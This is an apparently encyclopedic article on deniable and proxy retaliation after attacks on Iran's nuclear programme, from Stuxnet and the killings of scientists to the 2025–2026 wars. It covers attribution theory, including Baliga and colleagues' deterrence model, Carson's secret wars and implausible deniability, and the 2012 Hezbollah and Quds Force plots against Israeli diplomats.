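# Proxy and deniable retaliation after attacks on strategic technology

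## What deniable retaliation is, and the attacks on Iran that provoked it

Deniable retaliation is a state's response to an attack, carried out so that the state can dispute its involvement. The government may send its own agents under cover, or it may work through a militia, a criminal gang, a group of hackers or a friendly state. The practice matters most when the first attack hit something the government considers strategic, such as a nuclear programme, the scientists who run it or the computers it depends on. Such an attack is hard to ignore and often hard to answer in kind. Iran is the main case. Since 2010 its enemies have sabotaged its enrichment plants, killed its nuclear scientists and eventually bombed the plants, and governments including those of Israel, France and Britain have accused it of retaliating through proxies.

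A sponsor is a state that tolerates, pays, arms or directs others who attack for its benefit, and those attackers are its proxies. A proxy can be a militia, a criminal group, a hacker group, a company or an allied state. Attackers sometimes claim responsibility under a front name, an invented group name that doesn't identify anyone. These terms are neutral and apply equally to Iran and to the states that attacked it.

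Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack and who ordered it. An investigator may identify the attacker without learning who gave the order. In July 2021, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* of Israeli attacks on Iran, hackers filled the display boards of Iranian railway stations with false cancellations, and Iran blamed Israel and the United States. An Israeli-American cybersecurity company compared the code with earlier attacks and concluded that the likeliest culprit was Indra, a hacker group that opposes Iran's government. Iran had an obvious reason to discount a finding from a company with Israeli and American ties. But even if the company was right, its finding did not show whether a foreign government had paid Indra, encouraged it, or had nothing to do with it.

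### Degrees of involvement

Most arguments about a sponsor turn on how deeply it was involved. Roughly from the lightest involvement to the heaviest, the degrees are these:

1. Toleration. The state knows that a group is attacking foreigners from its territory and lets it operate unpunished.
2. Encouragement. Officials praise attacks, or name enemies in public, and leave sympathisers to draw the conclusion. ECFR's *Fridges to fighter bases*, a 2026 analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, quotes a statement reportedly from Iran's supreme leader that threatened retaliation "without geographical limitation" if the United States and Israel renewed their strikes. That was a threat to governments, but a sympathiser abroad could take it as an invitation.
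3. Payment. The state gives the group money, as a regular subsidy or as a fee for a job. The group may still pick its own targets.
4. Direction. The state tells the group or agent what to attack. In 2022 Israeli television aired a confession by an Iranian, Mansour Rasouli. He said that the Quds Force, the foreign-operations branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), had directed him to carry out three killings abroad: of a Jewish journalist in France, a US general in Germany and one of Israel's diplomats in Turkey. According to the Israeli press, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had kidnapped and questioned him inside Iran. He later said on video that they had tortured a false confession out of him.
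5. Arming. The state supplies weapons, and often training and intelligence with them. The Quds Force has done this since the 1980s for allied groups in Syria, Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen, according to USIP.
6. An allied state acting itself. Another government uses its own forces or secret services for the sponsor's benefit. Everyone may be able to see who struck, and the sponsor disputes only that it asked.

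The ranking is a poor guide to blame for any single attack. A sponsor that has armed a militia for decades may have had no say in a particular rocket launch, while one that paid a petty criminal a small fee to burn down a particular building chose the target. Each kind of involvement also leaves different evidence. Payments leave records and weapons can carry their maker's marks, but a command may pass by word of mouth, and toleration is a failure to make arrests, which may leave no record.

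### Sabotage and killings, 2010 to 2021

USIP divides the covert attacks on Iran's nuclear programme into two waves, one from 2010 to 2012, before the six major powers opened nuclear diplomacy with Iran, and another from 2018. The main events, with the parties whom Iran blamed, were:

- 12 January 2010: a bomb in Tehran killed Masoud Ali Mohammadi, a physics professor. State media blamed Israel and the United States.
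- June 2010: Stuxnet came to light, a computer virus that drove centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, until they broke. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that it destroyed at least 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Iran blamed Israel and the United States.
- 29 November 2010: attackers killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer, and on the same day injured Fereydoon Abbasi Davani, an isotope specialist whom the United Nations had put under sanctions. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad blamed the United States and Israel.
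- 23 July 2011: gunmen killed Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer. A deputy minister denied that he had worked on the nuclear programme; a former UN inspector alleged that he had worked on parts for a warhead's trigger. Iran again blamed both states.
- 11 January 2012: a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a supervisor at Natanz, and his driver. Iran held Israel and the United States responsible.
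- 2 July 2020: an explosion at Natanz wrecked a factory for advanced centrifuges and cost the programme months. American newspapers reported that Israel had planted a bomb.
- 27 November 2020: a roadside attack east of Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence had long regarded as the father of a covert weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel.
- 11 April 2021: an explosion cut the power to the Natanz centrifuges, with damage that could take up to nine months to repair. Iran blamed Israel.

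Counts of the dead scientists vary with the starting date. USIP counts five, from Ali Mohammadi to Fakhrizadeh. The Hill's *Israel teams with Iranian terror group in assassinations* starts in 2007, so its count had already reached five by early 2012.

Most of what the public learned about the attackers came from unnamed officials. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), The New York Times reported, citing participants in the programme, that President Barack Obama had secretly ordered the attacks on the Natanz computers, which began under George W. Bush with the code name Olympic Games. Obama sped them up even after a programming error let the virus escape from the plant. The Washington Post published a similar account within days, attributing the virus to US and Israeli experts, as Small Wars Journal noted in *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012).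 After Fakhrizadeh's death, Israel's intelligence minister, Eli Cohen, said on the radio that he did not know who was behind it, while a senior US official told CNN that Israel was. American and Israeli intelligence officials told The New York Times that Israel had played a role in the April 2021 explosion.

An anonymous briefing is not an admission, because the government can still refuse to comment. It is stronger evidence than Iran's word alone, though, and for Stuxnet two newspapers with their own sources reported much the same story. Israel could acknowledge an operation when it wanted to. Its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018, and three months later Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the documents in public.

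### The reports about Iranian exiles

A proxy may have carried out some of these attacks. In February 2012 the American broadcaster NBC reported that members of an Iranian dissident group, the People's Mujahedin of Iran, or Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), were killing the scientists, and that Israel's secret service financed, trained and armed them. *NBC* (2012), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, reproduced the central passage. At the time, the United States listed the MEK as a terrorist organisation and accused it of killing American servicemen and contractors in the 1970s. NBC relied on unnamed US officials and on Mohammad Javad Larijani, an aide to Iran's supreme leader, who said that the Mossad was training and paying MEK members.

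The MEK had already called the charge "absolutely false" the month before. Israel's Foreign Ministry declined to comment without seeing NBC's evidence, and the US officials said the Obama administration knew of the killings but was not involved, according to The Hill. Mahvi's *Assassination of Iranian Scientist and US Role*, a defence of the MEK, criticised NBC's story because one unnamed official had told the network that its inclinations were correct, while another had cautioned that the matter lacked clear confirmation. The Iran Policy Committee, an advocacy group, went further in its press release *NBC Deceived by Iran's Intelligence Ministry and Anonymous U.S. Sources* (2012). The Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS), to which the title refers, is separate from the IRGC.

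Iran had an interest in tying its exiled opponents to a foreign enemy, and Washington had an interest in distancing itself from the killings. But *Israel-Iran Covert Spy Games Become More Dangerous*, a commentary published the same month by Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the news stories about the Mossad and the MEK as reliable. The NBC report is best treated as a serious allegation by officials that nobody proved in public. If it was correct, Israel paid and armed a proxy, but that would not establish who chose each victim. Iran's leaders had made the charge before NBC aired it, and their belief mattered more for retaliation than proof did.

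### Open war, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the attacks became open, and anonymous briefings were no longer needed. On 13 June Israel began an air campaign whose first targets included Natanz and more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to BASIC's *US and Israeli strikes on Iran* (2025), and Vice President J. D. Vance publicly defended the operation. Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), condemned the strikes. He had said a few days earlier that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. The war lasted 12 days, and Iran fought it with its own missiles and drones.

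On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in what they called a "pre-emptive" joint strike (Dawn, *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes*, 2026). This began the 2026 Iran war. The opening wave consisted of nearly 900 air strikes and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of officials, according to Goel's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026). President Donald Trump said he aimed to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from obtaining nuclear weapons. The war also damaged nuclear sites again. Reuters (2026) reported that the IAEA had confirmed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. Nuclear News' *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that an attack on 27 March put the heavy-water plant at Khondab out of operation and that several strikes landed close to the Bushehr power reactor. Iran counts 17 waves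 of strikes on internationally monitored sites over the two years, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes over attacks on Iran's*.

Pakistan helped to broker a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that declared an end to military operations and allowed 60 days to reach a nuclear deal (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Eight days later an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, and the United States struck Iran the next day. *The US and Iran have blown past red lines* (Krauss, 2026) traces how the agreement then collapsed. The memorandum expired without a deal. On 9 November, a week after US forces hit an Iranian anti-aircraft system, Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over". Later that month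 CBS News reported that Washington and Israel were considering a new offensive (JNS, 2026, *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'*). On 1 December Qatar was still trying to revive the talks, and the strait was in dispute (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*).

All this makes the motive for an attack harder to identify. Even in February 2012, when a bomb wounded the wife of an Israeli defence representative in New Delhi, Brookings saw two grievances behind it, the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists and the killing in 2008 of Imad Mughniyah, a commander of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. Anyone attacking on Iran's behalf in late 2026 could be responding to the bombing of its nuclear sites, the death of Khamenei, the naval blockade of its ports or the use of European bases by American aircraft. Retaliation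 for strikes on technology would be at best a partial explanation.

### Why a weaker state might use a proxy

A weaker state does not always retaliate deniably. Outside the two wars, Iran also struck openly in April 2024, after an Israeli air strike killed three of its generals in Damascus. It launched more than 330 drones and missiles at Israel, and USIP judged the attack largely ineffective. An open strike on a well-defended enemy can reveal weakness, which is one reason to look for another method.

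Distance also makes proxies useful. ECFR notes that Europe's distance from Iran complicates Iranian strikes, and that Iran seems to have fired ballistic missiles unsuccessfully at the British-American base on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean early in the 2026 war. A proxy who already lives near the target can attack without a missile, but he needs instructions, money and good intelligence, and ECFR doubts that Iran has enough good intelligence. Iran has threatened to kill American officials since the United States killed the Quds Force commander, Qassem Soleimani, in 2020, but no such plot has succeeded.

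Attacking is still cheaper than defending, because hackers, criminals and small drones cost little and the defender has to protect every power station and water plant. A few successful attacks are enough to show that Iran can hit targets in Europe.

States also act through others because they fear retaliation. In ECFR's view, Iran used to avoid attacking European infrastructure and military bases because governments could treat such an attack as an act of war. Working through others lowers that risk without removing it. According to Brookings, Palestinian attackers backed by Iraq struck at Israel's ambassador in London in 1982, and Israel responded by invading Lebanon. Iraq avoided retaliation, as a sponsor hopes to, but the attack still started a war, from which Hezbollah emerged.

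Pressure at home pushes the other way, towards acting. After the Natanz explosion of April 2021, Foreign Minister Javad Zarif publicly promised revenge, and the IRGC's commander made a similar pledge after a drone attack on the Parchin military complex in May 2022. A government that makes such promises needs to be seen to keep them, and deniable retaliation serves this purpose rather poorly because the sponsor cannot claim credit. It can, however, hint at its role. After drones struck a weapons plant in Isfahan in January 2023, an unnamed Iranian official told Al Jazeera that Israel would receive a response, "as happened in the past", without specifying which past response he meant.

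Outsiders can largely only guess how much each of these motives matters, because a government that denies an attack cannot explain why it ordered it. The 2026 war offers one clue about escalation. Iran was already fighting the United States and Israel and fired on both openly, yet it has claimed none of the attacks in Europe and has called some of them false-flag operations, staged by someone else to incriminate it. ECFR suspects that Tehran has not decided how far to go there. But Iran would also not have claimed any of those attacks in which it had no part.

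## How deniability changes the victim's decision to respond

A sponsor that retaliates deniably needs the enemy to recognise the attack as an answer to its own, because otherwise the enemy learns nothing from it. The sponsor also needs the enemy's allies, courts and voters to stay unsure enough that they don't back a large response. These aims conflict because much of the evidence that convinces the enemy also reaches everyone else. In the 2012 plots against Israeli diplomats, for example, the bombs resembled the ones that had killed Iran's scientists, so both Israel and any newspaper reader could suspect a motive.

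The victim here is the state that suffers the retaliation, even if it struck first. It may have good reasons to do nothing, and the sponsor can give it more.

### A worked example

Suppose the victim is considering an air strike on a state that denies responsibility. Call p the victim's belief that the state is guilty, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call b the gain from hitting a guilty state, which might include stopping further attacks, a reputation for hitting back and satisfied voters. Call c the cost of hitting an innocent one, such as a new enemy or lost allies. Striking beats doing nothing if

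p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

For illustration, suppose b is 1 and c is 3, so a mistaken strike does three times as much harm as a correct one does good. The threshold is then 0.75. The victim starts with p at 0.5, and its investigators find evidence, such as a payment record, that is four times as likely to exist if the state is guilty as if it is innocent. Even odds become 4 to 1, p rises to 0.8, and the victim strikes. If the evidence is only twice as likely under guilt as under innocence, p rises to 0.67 and the victim holds back, even though it thinks the state is twice as likely to be guilty as innocent.

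The table shows the expected gain from three responses, with doing nothing as zero.

| Evidence is likelier under guilt by a factor of | p | Strike (b = 1, c = 3) | Strike (b = 1, c = 5) | Expelling diplomats (b = 0.4, c = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −1.00 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.24 |
| 10 | 0.91 | +0.64 | +0.45 | +0.33 |

A sponsor can therefore avoid a response by keeping the evidence weak, even if it looks suspicious. But the victim's starting belief matters as much as the evidence. If the suspect has just lost a nuclear plant and promised revenge on television, the victim may start with a 0.8 probability that the suspect is responsible, which is over the threshold for responding before anyone investigates. Iran's public vows of revenge after the attacks on Natanz and Parchin probably made its later denials harder to believe.

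The sponsor can also raise c. Moving it from 3 to 5 lifts the threshold to 0.83, so some evidence that would have justified a strike no longer does. The sponsor might do this by working through a militia in a country whose government the victim wants to keep as a friend, or by leaving clues that implicate a dangerous third state. The sponsor can also threaten to escalate if anyone strikes it. That threat mainly lowers b, because a guilty state can carry it out too, but this also raises the threshold. With b at 0.5 and c at 3, the victim needs to be 86 per cent sure.

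Victims can come close to retaliating against the wrong party. In 1998, while Washington was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, American investigators attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the case to motivate a mathematical model of the victim's decision whether to retaliate.

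Baliga and colleagues show that adding a weaker weapon to the victim's choices can weaken deterrence, as the table's last column illustrates. A victim that can expel diplomats will respond even at 0.67, where a strike would be reckless. But at 0.8 it also prefers expulsion to a strike, so the sponsor escapes the heavier punishment it would have suffered if the victim had no mild option. In their model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but the model leaves out some objections to drastic weapons, such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

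### Several suspects at once

A victim usually has more than one suspect, so Baliga and colleagues model several potential attackers facing one defender. The defender sees only a noisy signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it, so it can miss an attack, see one that never happened or blame the wrong party. They give Stuxnet as an example of a missed attack. While the virus was wrecking centrifuges, Iranian officials suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage from within. In the model, the defender retaliates when its belief in a suspect's guilt passes a threshold.

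When several states could be responsible for an attack, the defender's suspicion of each depends on how the others behave. If one state attacks more often, the defender becomes more willing to blame it for any given attack and less willing to blame the others, who can then attack more safely.

In one of the paper's invented examples, Iran is the victim, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates if it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran fails to detect a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go undetected, look Saudi or look Israeli. Israel uses four out of five opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia one out of two. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is therefore 76 per cent sure that Israel is responsible, and it retaliates.

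Iran then improves its detection so that it notices every Israeli attack, but a third of them now look Saudi. Looking Saudi is now poor evidence that an attack came from Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating for those attacks. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. This makes Iran less sure who is behind the attacks that look Israeli, and it stops retaliating for them as well. Both states end up attacking whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates, even though it has better information than before.

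Seeking certainty about who attacked can also backfire. Suppose American analysts learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When they don't find it, they become more inclined to dismiss a suspicious signal as a false alarm, even though the snippet is hard to find. In the paper's numerical example, this raises the chance that North Korea attacks from a quarter to a third. A sponsor with a known signature in its code or explosives therefore benefits somewhat from leaving it out, although its enemy may then fail to recognise the retaliation.

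The theory is also relevant to Iran's claim that some of the 2026 attacks in Europe were false-flag operations. In the model, a state that wants to disguise its attacks prefers to mimic an aggressive state whose own attacks are easy to identify, because the victim will readily believe that state is guilty. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, and Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools. Iran is thus a plausible state to impersonate, which makes its claim worth checking but is not evidence of who was behind any particular fire or bombing.

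Uncertainty about who attacked has kept even a very strong victim from retaliating. In the early 2000s, in a campaign later called Titan Rain, hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks. Investigators traced the campaign to internet addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the attacker. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) advises Washington to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by the same three modellers, warns that answering every attack with force risks hitting the wrong party and starting a far larger conflict.

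The model assumes that attackers know how good the victim's attribution is, and that a victim who knows the culprit always gains by retaliating. The Korean War is a counterexample to the second assumption.

### Rivals who keep quiet

Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea for more than two years. According to an interview on American RadioWorks, they wore Chinese uniforms, flew planes with Chinese markings and were ordered to speak Korean over the radio, but the Americans soon heard them speaking Russian. By early 1952 US intelligence agencies had concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*, cites a CIA estimate that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved. Washington kept this secret, and the documents stayed classified for about half a century.

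Carson, a political scientist, developed his explanation in an article on that war, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), and extended it to other wars in the book. He argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited but feared losing control of it, because an angry public might force a leader to hit back harder than he wished and each side might misread the other's intentions. Secrecy helped with both problems. It kept the provocation away from hawkish voters, and it showed the rival that the intervening state cared enough to fight but not enough to confront it openly. The side that detects the intervention also sends a signal by staying silent. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars* explains that this silence shows the detecting side is avoiding a position in which it would have to defeat the intervention.

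In the terms of the worked example, p was close to 1, but the United States still did not respond openly because b was small or negative. Publicity would have changed b, since a president loses support by doing nothing when voters know about Soviet pilots. The sponsor's denial makes it easier for the victim not to respond, which the victim may prefer.

By Carson's own count, his theory matched both the outcome and the reasoning in 12 of the 16 interventions he studied. The theory drew sympathetic but pointed criticism in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020). John Schuessler argued that rivals keep each other's secrets in wars they can accept losing, and that the pattern would not hold in a war over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks doubted that elected leaders would readily hide a firm response, because they would look weak while it stayed secret and deceitful if it leaked.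 Carson replied that a leader can use a closed briefing to show hawkish legislators that he is doing more than he appears to be. He also mentioned, without giving details, recent episodes between Iran and the United States in which, he wrote, covert reactions came across as a wish to calm things down and overt ones as an invitation to a wider conflict.

Schuessler's objection seems the most important one for deniable retaliation. Korea was a limited war in a third country, whereas no government can hide deaths from a bomb in its own capital. The victim can still decline to say who ordered the attack. That is easier after a failed plot or a damaged building than after a massacre, so a sponsor that relies on the victim's silence has a reason to keep the attack small. Carson claimed no "master cause" for wartime secrecy, and a government may also stay silent to protect its sources.

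### Denials that nobody believes

The victim often publicly accuses the sponsor, and hardly anyone believes the sponsor's denial. The traditional idea of covert action does not account for this. An American directive of 1948 required that the government be able to "plausibly disclaim" responsibility for covert operations if they came to light. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that many well-known operations never met this standard. American newspapers, for example, reported on the CIA's 1961 landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs while the exiles were still training for it. The paper uses the term "implausible deniability" for such operations, which are apparent but not acknowledged.

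By 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, at worst, nobody could prove Britain's involvement. A deniable operation could leave arguable evidence of official involvement, so long as ministers thought it politically feasible to deny complicity in Parliament or at the United Nations. Ministers therefore had to be able to get away with the denial, but their listeners did not have to believe it.

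Cormac and Aldrich find several uses for implausible denials. They can let a state show resolve without open war. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor could warn other governments with nuclear ambitions, especially Iran's, only if they disbelieved Israel's denials. Such denials can also let the other side back down. When US-backed forces killed dozens of Russians in Syria in February 2018, Moscow's refusal to acknowledge its role helped to defuse the crisis. Finally, they divide allies. A government that has to persuade others before it acts, as NATO's members do, loses time while they argue about what happened.

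When the victim needs other governments' consent to respond, its decision depends on what the most hesitant of them believes about who was responsible. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models an alliance that decides by a fixed voting rule. In the model, the attacker strikes only if the chance of a collective response is below B / (B + C), where B is what it gains by attacking and C is what it loses if the alliance responds. For example, if B is 1 and C is 3, the attacker goes ahead when that chance is under 25 per cent. With those values, a sponsor would attack even if the victim were certain of its guilt, provided the victim wouldn't act without an ally that had only a 20 per cent chance of agreeing.

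These theories are compatible because each concerns doubt in a different party. Baliga and colleagues explain why a victim that doesn't know the culprit holds back, Carson explains why a victim that does know may prefer to say nothing, and Cormac and Aldrich explain why a victim that publicly names the culprit may still act alone or late. Cormac and Aldrich draw on Carson's work for the point about escalation, but he mostly treats ambiguity as a way for rivals to limit a war, while they also treat it as a way for one side to divide and frighten the other. They rely on selected historical examples, which show that an implausible denial can be useful but not how often it is.

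### Where denial fails

Victims sometimes miss the message behind a deniable attack. Britain raided Indonesia in the mid-1960s to deter its army, but the raids failed because communication within that army was so poor, according to Cormac and Aldrich. By contrast, President Nasser of Egypt understood Britain's covert war against him in Yemen so well that he sent its organisers a Christmas card. If a sponsor hides its part too carefully, its enemy may blame the attack on criminals or an accident.

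The doubters can also become convinced. De Buchet (2025) contends in *Crisis of Secrecy* that better attribution has greatly strengthened NATO's collective response to Russian operations, and that Moscow has adapted by relying on attacks that others can identify but it won't acknowledge. Satellite images, smartphones and private investigators now expose operations that governments could once keep quiet. Bellingcat, an independent research group, apparently unmasked the Russian agents who travelled to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal. If a private group names the culprits, Carson's tacit arrangement breaks down whether or not the two governments want to keep it.

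A victim can respond without being sure who sponsored an attack, or hit someone other than the sponsor. Israel did the latter in 1982, when it answered an Iraqi-backed attack by invading Lebanon. Denial would not help a sponsor that cared about the country where the response fell. Cormac and Aldrich warn more generally that rumours and half-secrets make covert operations harder to control and raise the long-run risk of conflict.

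Denying an attack helps least against an enemy that has already decided to fight. The United States and Israel were bombing Iran openly from February 2026, so Iran could hardly avoid war with them by disowning an attack. The European governments, however, had not joined the bombing, although some had American aircraft at their bases. Each would have to persuade its own voters and allies before treating a fire or a shooting as an act of war by Iran.

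## Hezbollah's overseas network and the 2012 plots against Israeli diplomats

On 18 July 2012 a bomb at Burgas airport in Bulgaria killed five Israeli tourists and the Bulgarian driver of their bus. Israeli and American officials blamed the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. The bombing was the deadliest of the plots that year that they attributed to Hezbollah and the Quds Force. Several others targeted Israeli diplomats, and nearly all failed. Iran and Hezbollah denied any part in them.

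### How the two organisations divided the work

Hezbollah's branch for attacks abroad is called the Islamic Jihad Organization and is distinct from the Palestinian group Islamic Jihad. Much of the public account of it comes from *Hizballah and the Qods Force in Iran's Shadow War with the West* (2013) by Matthew Levitt, a former counterterrorism official at the US Treasury. Levitt relied heavily on Israeli intelligence officers, who had an interest in presenting Hezbollah and the Qods Force as parts of one Iranian campaign. He checked their account with American and European officials for a companion article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

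A bomb hit Israel's embassy in Buenos Aires in 1992, and another hit the city's AMIA Jewish community centre in July 1994, killing 85 people. Argentina indicted six senior Iranians over the 1994 bombing. The motive was disputed even then, according to *Iran and Hezbollah's Terror Escalation Against Israel*, a July 2012 analysis by the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism in Israel. Many observers thought the bombers were avenging an Israeli air raid on a Hezbollah training camp, but Argentine prosecutors suggested that Iran was punishing Argentina for suspending a contract to supply nuclear technology.

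After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hezbollah cut back its networks abroad to stay out of the American war on terrorism. It needed them again in February 2008, when a car bomb in Damascus killed Imad Mughniyah, its military chief. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, blamed Israel and promised an "open war". In May 2008 Azerbaijan uncovered an early attempt at revenge, a plan to bomb the Israeli embassy in Baku, and a court later gave two Lebanese men 15 years in prison. The Quds Force men who had helped them returned home. Levitt writes that Azerbaijan quietly released them, while the Israeli institute writes that they escaped. Turkey foiled another joint plot by Hezbollah and the Quds Force in September 2009, and the two began to blame each other.

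According to the Israeli officials, the killing of the physicist Masoud Ali Mohammadi in January 2010 led Iran's leaders to decide that Hezbollah had to rebuild its external branch and that the Quds Force would send its own men to attack instead of only assisting Hezbollah's. Hezbollah was to target Israeli tourists, who have little protection. A new Quds Force section, Unit 400, was to target Israeli, American, British and Gulf interests, including diplomats. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Inside the Octopus*, another Israeli analysis from 2012, gives the Quds Force's assassination section a different name and a different commander. Since outside analysts disagree even on the unit's name, they probably know less about its chain of command than their detailed accounts suggest.

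Police interviews with Hossam Yaacoub in Cyprus give the clearest view of how Hezbollah prepares a recruit. Police questioned Yaacoub, a 24-year-old with Lebanese and Swedish citizenship, in July 2012, and Levitt obtained the transcripts. Yaacoub first posed as a merchant, then invented a recruiter called Rami, and only after a week admitted that he had belonged to Hezbollah since 2007. A man had telephoned him without warning and invited him to a Hezbollah office for student affairs. Levitt thinks Yaacoub's Swedish passport and import business attracted Hezbollah.

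A series of instructors then spent about a year teaching him to keep his work secret and live under a cover story. In 2008 he carried an envelope to Turkey as a test, without learning what was in it. He took short military courses in southern Lebanon, where trainees and instructors wore hoods to hide their identities from one another. In 2009 Hezbollah paid for a holiday in Cyprus so that his later business trips there would look natural. From 2010 it paid him $600 a month. By the time he returned to Cyprus to watch Israeli tourists, he had been preparing for five years. Hezbollah had recruited him before the killing of Mughniyah and before the killings of the scientists from 2010 on, so it hadn't built this network to avenge either.

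The Quds Force prepared more hastily. Its operatives made short trips, usually on Iranian passports, rented flats and hired local people to help them. Levitt blames rushed planning and the promotion of mediocre managers for the force sending out teams that had never trained together.

### Baku, New Delhi, Tbilisi and Bangkok

In January 2012, Azerbaijani authorities made the first arrests, breaking up a group of local criminals who, they said, planned to kill Israel's ambassador and two employees of a Jewish school in Baku. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Iranian and Hezbollah Terrorist Attacks against Israeli Targets Abroad* (2012) reports that their handler, an Azerbaijani fugitive living in Iran, had smuggled weapons to them and promised them $150,000. By early 2012 police had arrested about two dozen people, and they believed the group had also been watching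 American diplomats. Nobody was hurt. American officials concluded that the Quds Force ran the plots, perhaps with help from Hezbollah. But a US law-enforcement official said that Hezbollah had paid gang members $150,000 each to attack the school, so accounts differ on who financed the plots.

On 12 January, acting on an Israeli tip, Thai police arrested Hussein Atris, a Lebanese man with a Swedish passport, at Bangkok airport. He led them to a building where he and a housemate had stored about four tonnes of chemicals for making explosives. Shipping forms suggested that some of the chemicals were going abroad. *Whatever Happened to the A-Team of Terrorism* (Weisburd, 2012) reports that Atris insisted the material was for another Asian country. Israeli intelligence officials surmised that he had been keeping a depot for Hezbollah when it told him to attack tourists.

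A month later the Quds Force's own campaign began. On 13 February a motorcyclist attached a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi. The explosion wounded Tal Yehoshua Koren, the wife of the defence representative, her driver and two people in another car. Police named the bomber as Houshang Afshar Irani, an Iranian. NDTV reported that he had visited India in spring 2011, returned on 29 January 2012 and left for Malaysia within hours of the attack. Indian police described him and four other Iranians as IRGC members.

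The police case rested partly on telephone records. According to Gulf News' *Attack on Israeli diplomat's wife*, one of the Bangkok suspects had given a contact number on an Indian visa application, and investigators found contact between that number and an Indian number Irani was using. Levitt adds that a phone number Irani used in India in 2011 was also in use that June in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital. Georgia and Thailand shared information with the Delhi police. Iran gave them none, although a police team travelled there twice.

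The court case was much weaker. In March 2012 police arrested Syed Mohammad Ahmad Kazmi, an Indian journalist who worked for Iranian media, and accused him of helping Irani watch the embassy. He denied it. Gareth Porter, an investigative journalist, argued that police had built a false case. According to Porter, a statement attributed to Kazmi said that he left his phone at home whenever he met Irani, which would explain why phone records didn't place him near the embassy. Delhi police had used the same explanation in a 2007 terrorism case, and the court had not believed it. This criticism weakens the charge against Kazmi but not the evidence of a telephone link between the Iranians. India's Supreme Court granted Kazmi bail in late 2012, according to Rediff (2013), and by January 2020 no court had framed charges against him.

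On the same day as the Delhi bombing, a Georgian employee of the Israeli embassy in Tbilisi noticed that his car was dragging something. Police found a magnetic bomb and defused it.

On 14 February an explosion tore the roof off a rented house in Bangkok, apparently because the occupants had set off one of their own bombs. Three Iranians fled. One of them, Saeid Moradi, threw a bomb at a taxi that refused to pick him up, wounding the driver and four bystanders, and then blew off his own legs while trying to throw another at the police. They found more magnetic bombs in the house, like those used in India and Georgia. A Thai court jailed Moradi for life in 2013 for attempted murder and gave Mohammad Khazaei 15 years for possessing explosives. Malaysia extradited a third man, Masoud Sedaghatzadeh, some years later. Thailand sent all three home in November 2020, and Iranian state television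 presented their return as an exchange for Kylie Moore-Gilbert, an academic Iran had imprisoned, according to The New Arab's *Thailand confirms return of Iranians held over 2012 bomb plot*.

Hezbollah and the Quds Force were preparing attacks in Bangkok at the same time, and Levitt thinks Hezbollah didn't know about the Iranian team. The Iranians went ahead even after Atris's arrest alerted the police. That is fairly good evidence that the two organisations ran separate operations, whatever their leaders had agreed.

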